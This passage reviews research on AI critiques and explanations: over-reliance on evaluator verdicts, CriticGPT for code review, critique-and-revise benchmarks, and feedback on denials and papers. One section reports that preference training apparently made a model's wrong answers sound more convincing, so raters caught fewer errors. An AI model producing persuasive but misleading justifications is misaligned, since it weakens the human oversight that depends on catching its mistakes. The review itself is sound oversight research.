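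The main analysis covers the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident. It was right about only 60.5% of these, so people had a chance to improve on it. Ten groups, averaging about 72 people, saw different parts of the AI's output. The table gives the accuracy of four groups, split by whether the AI's verdict was right.

| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
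| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% (no significant change) |
| Verdict alone | Significantly above no help | Slightly below no help, not significantly |
| Verdict, evidence and reasoning | 86% | Significantly below no help |

When people saw the full explanation, they followed the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses in accuracy roughly cancelled out. Neither the verdict alone nor the verdict with evidence and reasoning significantly raised overall accuracy, so there is no sign that the explanation was useful on these sentences.

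It is less certain that the reasoning did more harm than the verdict alone. Jain and colleagues mainly compared each group with the one that had no help. When the AI was wrong, the verdict-only group did worse than the group with no help, but the difference fell just short of significance. A significant loss in one group and a non-significant loss in another do not show that the two groups differ significantly from each other.

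Raters' overall accuracy rose significantly, to 73.3%, only when they saw search results with quoted evidence and no verdict or reasoning. The paper reports 69.3% accuracy without help, but the two figures in the first row of the table work out to about 67.4%, so the gain was four to six points. A developer might therefore do better to show raters the evaluator's evidence but not its conclusion, at least when the evaluator's confidence is low.

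The benefit didn't last once people had more practice and their unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quoted evidence then made no significant difference on the difficult sentences, and the full output with the AI's confidence made people significantly less accurate. Practised raters probably had less to learn from the evidence and were more likely to replace a correct answer with a wrong one when they deferred to the AI.

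*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) found over-reliance among people who checked facts with ChatGPT's explanations. In a smaller experiment, reported in *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026), nineteen students judged whether a model's answers to competition-level maths problems were right, sometimes with the model's justification and sometimes without it. They were correct 83.6% of the time without the justification and 80.9% with it. Each student judged eight answers each way, so the difference is about 4 judgments out of 152 and could easily be chance. The justifications also came from the model that gave the answers, not from an evaluator explaining a verdict.

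For larger tests, Zhu and colleagues used LLM raters and a score that detects blind trust. They sorted answers into four groups by whether the answer was right and whether the rater had judged it correctly without the justification, then averaged the rater's accuracy across the groups. A rater that accepts every answer gets 0.5, however good the answering model is.

On school maths problems, training one small model on preferences made its justifications less helpful for catching mistakes. Raters had accepted some wrong answers when they saw no justification. When shown the model's justifications, they caught 71.7% of such answers before the model was trained on preferences and 60.2% afterwards. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the training made wrong answers sound more convincing. The trained model may also have made fewer obvious mistakes, so the remaining ones would be harder to catch.

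### Reviewing code with CriticGPT

OpenAI tested critiques on one of its own tasks, checking code written by ChatGPT. The company trains models on contractors' ratings of the models' answers, and a contractor who misses a bug may give a faulty program a high rating. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4, to quote passages from a program and comment on what was wrong with them.

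In one example, a program should open only files inside the folder "/safedir", but it checks only whether the file's path starts with those characters. CriticGPT flagged that files in another folder whose name starts the same way would also pass, and it suggested a safer method. It also listed as a problem that the program could open files only for reading, which is a minor point at most.

The study used two kinds of bugs. Contractors inserted the first kind into ChatGPT's programs, described each one and checked that an existing critic missed it at least once in three attempts. The second kind occurred naturally in programs that a contractor had marked down for a clear fault. The natural bugs were more realistic but milder and easier to find, since a person had already caught each one.

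Other contractors compared critiques without knowing who had written them. On inserted bugs, they preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. The preferences were weaker on natural bugs:

| Comparison | Win rate | 69% interval |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT vs person | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% |
| Person with CriticGPT vs person alone | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% |
| CriticGPT vs ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% |

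A 95% interval would be about twice as wide and would still exclude 50% in all three rows. The human critics had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique.

Contractors also rated whether each critique was comprehensive (missed no clear and severe problem) and whether it contained a nitpick or an invented bug. People working alone wrote the fewest comprehensive critiques, but also the fewest nitpicks and invented bugs. People helped by CriticGPT wrote critiques about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own. They included nitpicks and invented bugs more often than people working alone, but less often than CriticGPT. ChatGPT included them most often.

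McAleese and colleagues pre-filled the contractors' form with CriticGPT's comments. Contractors often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often added their own. CriticGPT therefore seems to have found most of the extra bugs, while people contributed mainly by removing bad comments. The team of contractors and CriticGPT made fewer false claims than the model alone did at a similar level of coverage, so Jain and colleagues' remark that the team could not exceed the AI's own performance is true only of the bugs found.

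None of these results measures usefulness as defined above, because the comparison was with people who had no help. Another test in the paper seems closer to measuring it. CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT training answers, most of them not code, that one contractor had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases they found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without critiques, only 6% got a similarly poor rating.

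The gap between 24% and 6% overstates what the explanations contributed. The 24% comes only from answers that CriticGPT had flagged as faulty, which probably contained more faults to begin with. Showing contractors the same answers with only the warning "this answer has a problem" would separate the effect of the warning from that of the explanation.

In the most direct test of people's decisions, contractors had 20 minutes to pick which of two solutions to a hard programming problem passed its tests, without running any code. Critiques from an early version of the critic didn't help significantly, because the critic couldn't find the bugs either. Farrag's results on short programs suggest that critics have improved since 2024, but it would take a new experiment to show whether critiques from newer models help people choose between two solutions.

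### More bugs found, more false alarms

McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more comments caught more bugs but also contained more nitpicks and inventions. They controlled the balance with a search. The system generates 28 critiques of the same program and keeps the one with the highest value of

reward score + λ × number of quoted passages.

The reward score is another model's prediction of how contractors would rate the critique. Raising λ favours longer critiques, which catch more bugs and make more false claims. McAleese and colleagues don't know which setting would produce the best training data.

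A simple calculation shows why no single setting suits everyone. Suppose one more comment has probability p of being right. Catching the bug saves b, and dealing with a false comment costs c. The comment is worth including if p·b > (1 − p)·c, which means

p > c/(b + c).

In an invented case, a missed bug wastes two hours and a contractor needs five minutes to dismiss a false comment. A comment is then worth including if its chance of being right is above 5/125, or 4%. If the reader is a model that obeys every comment, a false one may break a working program and also waste two hours, which raises the threshold to 50%. The calculation assumes that the contractor checks every comment with the same care, but someone who has just dismissed nineteen false comments may not look closely at the twentieth.

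### Scoring a critique by the revision

Researchers can measure whether a critique helps a model without asking for anyone's opinion. They give the model the critique, let it revise its answer and check whether the new answer is right.

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RealCritic*, argued for this test after examining a common shortcut, which is to count a critique as good if its verdict is correct. People rated critiques from an existing benchmark that uses the shortcut. They rated 32% of the critiques with correct verdicts as low quality, compared with 22% of those with wrong verdicts, so a correct verdict was no sign of a better critique in that sample.

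The RealCritic benchmark has 2,093 answers to maths and science questions, about half of them right. A model critiques each answer and then writes a corrected one. Leaving every answer alone would give a score of about 50%. These are the average shares of right answers over the benchmark's eight sets of questions:

| Model | Answering from scratch | After critiquing its own answer | After critiquing another model's answer |
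|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 59.3% | 62.6% | 65.6% |
| Mistral Large | 58.9% | 57.1% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 67.6% | 62.5% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.0% | 61.0% | 57.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.0% | 51.7% | 55.8% |
| GPT-4o | 58.6% | 54.1% | 55.1% |

All six models raised accuracy above the initial 50% when they corrected other models' answers, but four of them did no better than they had by answering from scratch. Only o1-mini, the one reasoning model in the group, also improved its own answers. On science and technical questions from the MMLU benchmark, GPT-4o's corrections lowered the share of right answers from 50% to 37%.

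The same model wrote the critique and the correction, so a good solver could score well without using its own critique. Tang and colleagues adjusted the prompt and added a check to discourage this, but they didn't include a control in which the model was given only the verdict of right or wrong. Such a control matters because the verdict "wrong" is useful even without a critique, since it prompts the model to try again.

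Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, kept the two roles apart. One copy of Qwen2.5-Coder wrote a program, a second copy critiqued it, and the first then revised it. Training rewarded the critic with 1 if the revised program passed every test and 0 if it didn't. On a set of hard competition problems, the results after one revision were:

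| Feedback | Programs that pass | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88% | – | – |
| Raw test results | 8.97% | 2.42% | 1.33% |
| Critique based on the test results | 11.76% | 3.88% | 0.00% |
| Untrained model's critique | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% |
| Trained critic's critique | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% |

The second and third rows come close to the usefulness formula. Both the critic and the reviser had the test results in some form, and turning them into a written critique raised the pass rate by 2.8 points. The trained critic did equally well without seeing any test results. Much of its advantage over the untrained critic came from finding more fixable faults, and the rest came from breaking fewer correct programs.

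The critic had trained only with Qwen, but its critiques also helped a different model, GPT-4o, on the same problems. GPT-4o's pass rate rose from 20.6% to 23.0% after one revision and to 25.5% after up to five. But on a set of easier programs, its pass rate barely changed (77.7% to 77.8%), and on a third set the untrained critic helped GPT-4o more than the trained one did.

### Acting on a true reason

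*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* also judges explanations by their consequences, for people whose requests a rule system has denied. In one case, a family applying for public housing has assets above the limit and owns a home suitable to live in, and either fact is enough for a denial. Gemma-4-12B, an open model from Google, mentioned only the assets. Its explanation is true, but if the family reduces its assets and reapplies, it will be denied again because of the home.

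Let R₁, …, Rₘ be the separate reasons for the denial, each a set of facts that is sufficient by itself. Let C be the facts the explanation cites, apart from what the applicant is asking for. Some change to the cited facts can reverse the decision exactly when

C ∩ Rᵢ ≠ ∅ for every i,

which means that the explanation cites at least one fact from each reason. A single true reason is enough only if it shares a fact with all the others. The study's LLM judges could therefore fairly rate most explanations as correct, even though many would not have led to approval.

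The study tested 20 models on denials, most of which had several such reasons. The share of explanations that met the condition ranged from 23% for Gemma-3-12B to 99% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The average for the five strongest commercial models fell to 84% when a denial had four or more reasons. An instruction to name every rule behind the denial raised the rates of 14 weaker models by 14 to 61 percentage points.

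Even this test is lenient, because an explanation passes if any change to the facts it cites would change the decision, including a change it never suggests. When 13 models wrote explanations to the applicant and the study made exactly the changes they suggested, between 8% and 56% of the explanations led to approval, depending on the model. Under the more lenient test, the range was 37% to 95%.

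LLM evaluators can create the same problem. Suppose the summary with the wrong founding year also had the wrong founder's name, and either error alone was enough for a score of 2. The explanation about 1987 would be specific and correct, but correcting the year would leave the score at 2. A program can compute whether advice will work when the rules are fixed, but for an essay or a summary, a researcher would have to make the suggested change and run the evaluator again.

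### Why a model's success doesn't settle the matter for people

A critique that raises a revising model's pass rate contains something that model can use, but a person may not be able to use it.

An explanation may help a model but not a person, because the two may know different things. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, the same kind of justification that did not help students raised the accuracy of three LLM raters from 55.0% to 84.8% when they had to answer immediately. When the raters could reason first, it raised their accuracy by only about six points, from 85.0% to 90.8%. The justification mostly supplied reasoning that the raters had not done themselves, and students who had already worked out the problem had little use for it. A beginner may also learn from a comment that a strong model doesn't need.

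People also have to decide whether to believe the critique. In Xie and colleagues' experiment, the model simply revised the program, and tests then checked whether the revision worked. A contractor reading a critique of an essay has no such tests, and a persuasive but false comment may do more harm than a vague one.

A model can easily process five rounds of long comments, but a person may give up after the first page. The trained critic also tended to prompt larger rewrites than the untrained model did, and a programmer who has to maintain the code may prefer a small repair that is easy to understand. On one set of problems, 16.6% of the revised programs timed out, compared with 10.5% of the first attempts.

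A revising model may even benefit from text that would mislead a person, as Kunz and colleagues' classifier may have. The study of denied requests also tested language models as readers. After seeing one correct reason, the models chose changes that addressed every reason in only 1% to 4% of trials, compared with 11% to 96% after seeing all the reasons. This is a good argument for complete explanations but, according to the study, it isn't evidence of how people would act.

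### What authors said about machine feedback

People who receive feedback on their own work can judge well whether it told them anything new. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?*, asked 308 researchers in AI and computational biology about GPT-4's comments on papers they had written. Half found the feedback helpful and another 7% very helpful. About 65% thought that, at least to some extent, it included points that human reviewers had overlooked or underemphasized. One researcher said the feedback included a question about data privacy and a suggestion for a visualization, both important points that the reviewers had missed.

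The paper's headline comparison with human reviewers is that 82.4% of the researchers found the feedback more beneficial than that of at least some reviewers. That figure includes the 41.9% of all participants who chose the answer "less helpful than many, but more helpful than some". Only 20.4% rated the feedback more helpful than human feedback in general.

Participants complained most about a lack of specific, actionable advice. One called the potential reasons for rejection "too vague and not domain specific", and another wanted a deeper critique of the model's architecture. About 31% thought the feedback was at least as specific as a typical peer review. A separate comparison of comments on conference papers suggests why the feedback was vague. GPT-4 was about seven times as likely as human reviewers to comment on the implications of the research, and about eleven times less likely to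 comment on its novelty. It also asked for experiments on more datasets about twice as often, a request that would apply to many papers.

The complaint and the praise are compatible. A general comment can remind an author of something they forgot to discuss, and the author knows the paper well enough to supply the missing detail. A contractor checking an unfamiliar program can't fill in that detail, so the same feedback may be more useful to the author of a work than to someone who has to grade it.

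Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their participants, who had volunteered, were probably more interested in AI than most researchers. GPT-4 is also an old model now. More importantly, the survey recorded opinions, not whether anyone's paper improved. Mun and colleagues came closer to measuring this by counting the comments that authors promised to act on, but authors can also promise revisions to satisfy a reviewer. To measure usefulness, a study could give some authors only a score and others the score with comments, then have experts grade the revised papers without knowing which group each author was in.
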